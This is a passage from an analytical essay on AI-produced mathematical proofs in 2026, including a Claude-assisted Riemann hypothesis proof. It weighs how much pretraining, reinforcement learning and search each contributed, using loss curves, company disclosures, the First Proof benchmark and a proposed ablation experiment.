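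The original Lean library assumes nothing beyond Mathlib. Alpöge and Claude also had to formalize any published theorem that the argument needed and Mathlib lacked, so the number of lines is a poor guide to the amount of new mathematics. No earlier source seems to contain the determinant of chained lifts, or the use of a very long chain to do for whole numbers what repeated roots do for polynomials.

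### A new connection or a new technique

In March 2026 Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why mathematicians prize such problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes him as fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created". The alternative, Tao said, was for somebody to discover a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. On the scale from retrieval to new concepts, a new type of mathematics is the fourth step and a new connection is the third.

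In its third step, the proof takes a method for counting solutions modulo a prime, carries it out with automorphic forms, and uses the result to control a sum over primes. Specialists in each of these areas knew their own part. Some of the connections also existed, since number theorists have long studied L-functions through automorphic forms, but nobody had used them to give whole numbers a substitute for multiplicity.

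The fourth step is harder to establish, because each lift in the chain is a standard operation. The new parts are repeating it √X times and what the repetition achieves. Galois's groups are on the scale because they explained much more than the equations he started with. The case for the chained lifts would be stronger if mathematicians could use them on problems that are not about zeros.

There is already some evidence that the method can be reused, though so far only for a closely related theorem. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes a sequence of generalizations, the third of which concerns zeta functions of number fields. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math proved this third generalization for a large class of fields, including the field of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions.

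For now, the third step is secure and the fourth is plausible. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

Calegari is enthusiastic about the result but cautious about what it means. He borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison of mathematics to a library that holds every possible book. He says Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the wording unintentionally suggests a lack of agency, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. The metaphor also obscures the size of the library. Most of the books are nonsense, and finding the right one takes the judgment whose origin is in dispute.

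Calegari ends by saying that "the work on RH can begin", and some of it has. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a number theorist, gave a talk at Cambridge on the proof that nearly overfilled the lecture theatre.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Williams notes that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Alpöge's timeline covers six weeks.

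### A manuscript written without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a draft by Alessandro Masullo called *The Music of the Primes*. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he presented it as a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before anyone announced it.

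*历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), from the Chinese news service Cailian, reports that the draft has 940 pages and took about 12 years, beginning when Masullo was a graduate student. He says the mathematics is complete but the writing is unfinished, and that he knew the draft contained many errors. About eight hours after its release, mathematicians who had read it with the help of AI reported problems. One key calculation may be wrong, and one deduction does not hold. The draft has only a placeholder where the main theorem should be stated and proved.

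Calegari thought Vakil should not have posted the draft because, given Vakil's position, posting it amounts to an endorsement. Calegari had heard of very ambitious claims by Masullo since about 2017 and doubted them, though he stresses that he has never met Masullo. He also gives little weight to the AI-written objections, since ChatGPT often makes a serious-sounding complaint about an error that is easy to fix.

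Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees. He argues that a proof used to exist only together with its author's understanding of it, but can now exist without it, so it would make no sense to throw away a correct proof for lack of understanding. He adds that Masullo will deserve praise if he completes a different argument or if his ideas lead to a new proof. As of late November the manuscript was not a proof, and Conrad said that it was undergoing major revision.

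## How much is owed to pretraining, reinforcement learning and search

The AI proofs of 2026 came from systems that combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and search, sometimes with many copies working together. A finished proof therefore doesn't show which of the three mattered. The experiments on string functions and coloured grids could separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning because the researchers controlled the training. For the models that proved famous theorems, outsiders have only what the companies disclose and a few indirect tests.

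### What the companies disclose

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." The phrase doesn't indicate how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same model, has more than 70 pages, of which about one covers data and training.

A later, unreleased model wrote the October papers. OpenAI's published material on them describes how the model ran but not how it was trained. The computing figures do limit how much search could have contributed. Leech and colleagues point out that an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro rules out the typical result having come from a swarm of 10,000 agents like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

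*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tests its models on open problems during development, and that it found the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture this way. The published proofs are therefore the successes from a long series of tests on successive models. To credit a result to pretraining, reinforcement learning or search, we would want to know which model first solved the problem and what OpenAI had changed since the previous model.

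Anthropic's most useful disclosure is a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showing how well the company's models have predicted text after pretraining. Alpöge's account of the Riemann hypothesis covers the six weeks of work with Claude but not how Anthropic trained Claude.

Google DeepMind has disclosed the most, at least about AlphaProof, including that it trained on 300,000 human proof steps and 80 million practice statements. But AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus use the company's Gemini models without further training, so explaining where their ability came from requires knowing how Gemini was trained.

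### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded the day after the October release in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He noted that outsiders could not tell from the announcement what the system's architecture, training or failure rate was, or whether it wrote each proof in one go or revised it using feedback from Lean. He wrote that it might be a step toward general intelligence, or might "just be a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" in a field where a program can check the answers.

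OpenAI has answered one item on his list by giving the number of problems it posed, about one in eleven of which led to a result. His guess about Lean is harder to assess. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI said it would add more formalizations as it obtained them, so the model could evidently produce a paper without a proof checked in Lean. Lean may still have scored millions of attempts during training. AlphaProof, which also trained on synthetic data in the form of machine-translated statements, shows that such training works.

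If Marcus's guess is right, the system learned to prove new theorems from generated exercises, with a program checking its work. That would be a major success for the kind of learning that Silver and Sutton advocate, although Marcus means his guess to play down the results. He doubts that the ability extends to subjects without a checker, but the theorems would be just as new if it didn't.

The evidence on generality is mixed. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A system that could only do mathematics would not score that high in software engineering. However, Astra is not the model behind the October papers, and software is also a field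 where programs can check the work by running tests.

Another finding supports Marcus's view. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress on several measures and found none on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, part of the recent progress is specific to the conditions that companies train for.

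### What pretraining loss measures

Marcus's guess leaves out pretraining, and figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that this is a serious omission. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His view is nearly the opposite of Silver and Sutton's.

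The measure he uses is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It shows how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each position in the text, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm and change its sign. Then average over all positions:

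```
loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
```

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three correct tokens of a short text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

The test text has to be new to the model, or memorization would look like good prediction. OpenAI tests on its own internal code. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes about that model, someone describes this codebase as text that "we know is not out there".

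虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, gives the main points on Pachocki's curve. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token, using the geometric mean:

| Point on the curve | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | below 0.8 | above 45% |
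| A run of solved open problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Possible next jump in ability | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

The small differences in loss multiply over a long text. If the average loss on a key lemma 40 tokens long falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model becomes e^(40 × 0.15), or about 400, times as likely to write exactly that lemma. The loss on internal code will not carry over exactly to mathematics, but a small gain in prediction could turn a practically unreachable step into an occasional one. Reinforcement learning can then build on those occasional successes.

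### Two periods on one curve

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

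Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which comes afterwards. The scoring of proofs therefore did not make the loss fall faster. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year when the loss reached about 0.76, and solutions then began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. Because OpenAI's models had gone through reinforcement learning long before that, reinforcement learning alone does not obviously explain why the solutions began when they did.

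The earlier part of the same curve supports the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Language models won their first Olympiad gold medals in that period, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 728 with a proof that has no known precedent. So a model could produce modest new mathematics with pretraining hardly better than GPT-4's.

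GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, provides the reverse comparison. Its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not train it to reason at length. The run of solved problems did not begin with GPT-4.5, so a low loss was not enough either. The famous results, from the unit distance conjecture onward, came when OpenAI had both a lower loss and mature reasoning training. This fits the idea that their effects multiply, though a handful of models from one company can't establish it.

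The curve itself may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer, which makes each one harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress in the years when the curve was flat.

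The bend may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw acknowledges that this is partly guesswork. If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration was a one-time catch-up, but the models still became much better predictors just before they began to solve famous problems.

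### Evidence for reinforcement learning

Broad measures of ability point more toward reinforcement learning. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

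Several things changed within a few months around the 2024 jump, so the dates alone can't show which one caused it. Epoch AI lists more computing power per question, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The first is search, the second is training, and the third depends on both.

OpenAI's prediction loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broad indices of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model that predicts better but makes poor use of a long answer would then show little improvement on a benchmark. METR gave this hypothesis less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, how well a model uses its thinking time is separate from how well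 it predicts.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning also contribute to each other. 虎嗅网 reports that some researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra traced key insights to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at doing complex reasoning without writing it out. Some of what looks like a skill from later training may therefore come from better pretraining.

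Raschka suggests that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it reach that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows. This resembles Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model can already do. Raschka's account is a useful first approximation, but it leaves out the skill of combining known steps, which a model acquired during later training in the experiments on nested string functions.

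### First Proof

Disclosures and trend lines can't show whether a model found a proof or remembered it. The First Proof project was designed to rule out remembering by using problems with no solutions online. Its organisers were responding to companies advertising their models with advanced mathematics problems, whether or not mathematicians cared about those problems.

The math test covered in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) began with a pilot round in February 2026. The article reports that AI companies' internal systems did far better than their public models. Looking up answers cannot explain that gap, since no system had them. But an internal system may differ from a public one in pretraining, reinforcement learning and search all at once, and the companies revealed little about theirs.

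For the second round, in June, the team admitted only publicly available models and set stricter rules. OpenAI was the only company to accept them, with ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. The other three systems came from academic groups, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one at Princeton. Paid experts graded the answers in two days at Harvard, though grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more.

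ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on how one counts borderline answers. IMProofBench, the system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, solved six or seven. The four systems together solved no more than seven, so the other three added little or nothing to IMProofBench's results.

Across the successes, Howlett writes, the models were good at finding obscure references and persistent in trying well-worn techniques on new problems. One model used a strategy that the people who set the problem had considered but found too tedious to carry out. Most of this is applying known techniques to new problems, the second step of the scale. First Proof hides the answer, but the models can still draw on everything else in print, from memory or by searching. The design tests for recombination but cannot detect anything beyond it, because mathematicians had already proved each statement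 by human methods.

The models also produced a great deal of rubbish, which the graders had to read. A base model given an unsolved problem will often say that it is too hard, or invent a solution or a citation. Developers counter this with other models that check the work, give feedback and prompt another attempt. Howlett says that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is several models combined in this way. The October results therefore took more computation than they seem to, because even three hours of a Pro model already involves search.

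### Taking one ingredient away

Comparing IMProofBench with ChatGPT-5.5 Pro comes close to a controlled experiment on search. Both use the same ChatGPT model, but when IMProofBench gets stuck it can consult a "council" of other language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The council seems to have raised the number of problems solved by about two out of ten.

That is a small number. If both systems could solve 55% of such problems, IMProofBench would come out ahead by two or more problems about a quarter of the time by luck, assuming the results on different problems are independent. The council also adds more than search, since Claude and Gemini had their own pretraining and reinforcement learning and may know things that ChatGPT does not.

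Results from AlphaProof Nexus suggest a different answer, since its simplest version also solved all nine Erdős problems that the full system solved. But that comparison left out every problem on which the full system failed.

The cleanest test for memorisation is to use problems solved after a model's training data ends, as in Epoch AI's benchmark of recently solved Erdős problems. This rules out a memorised solution, but the model may still rely on techniques it learned from older papers.

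OpenAI nearly tested the effect of extra training when it switched its Navier–Stokes agents to a further trained model partway through the run. But its staff also changed several other things in that run, so nobody can tell from the outcome which change led to the solution.

### The experiment that would settle it

A proper experiment would vary pretraining, reinforcement learning and search independently. It would use 100 problems that were open when the training data ended, stated in Lean so that proofs can be checked automatically. Two base models, one from before the 2026 fall in loss and one from after it, would each be trained once with the older, lighter reinforcement learning and once with the newer kind. The four resulting models would each be run with a small and a large search budget, and with and without access to published papers, for a total of 16 conditions.

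The crossed models would be the informative ones. If the old base model with the new reinforcement learning solved nearly as many problems as the full system, the credit would belong mostly to reinforcement learning. If the new base model with the lighter reinforcement learning did nearly as well, the credit would belong mostly to pretraining. If both did badly and only the combination succeeded, the credit could not be divided between them. This last outcome is quite likely, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from.

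Ten attempts per problem in each condition would total 16,000. At the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result, these would cost $1.6 million to $16 million, and somewhat more with the large search budgets. The Navier–Stokes proof cost an amount within that range, so a large company could afford the experiment. Training the two crossed models would cost extra.

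Another test needs no new training. Researchers can take a proof that a system found and record the probability that the base model and the fully trained model each give to every token. The later training helped with the steps that were very unlikely under the base model but likely under the trained one. However, the same idea can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean that the base model would never have had the idea.

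Neither test fully separates discovery from recombination, because both leave the literature in the model's memory, even if the model can't access papers while it works. A strict test would require pretraining a model on a library with one theory removed. For the unit distance conjecture, this could mean removing everything on class field towers, including the 1964 work of Golod and Shafarevich. A model that still found the counterexample would have had to invent the towers itself or find a substitute. This test would be very expensive. It would also be hard to do cleanly, because later papers mention a theory in passing, and a few sentences might be enough for the model to reconstruct it.

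Outsiders can run experiments of this kind on small open models, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with a network whose entire pretraining they controlled, but those models don't solve famous open problems. Running the experiments on the models that do would require the base models, the training data and the reinforcement learning setup. Customers get only the finished product, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep the rest private. Pachocki writes that even publishing the loss curve helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, and they could use a table showing which ingredient produced the theorems to decide where to spend their money.
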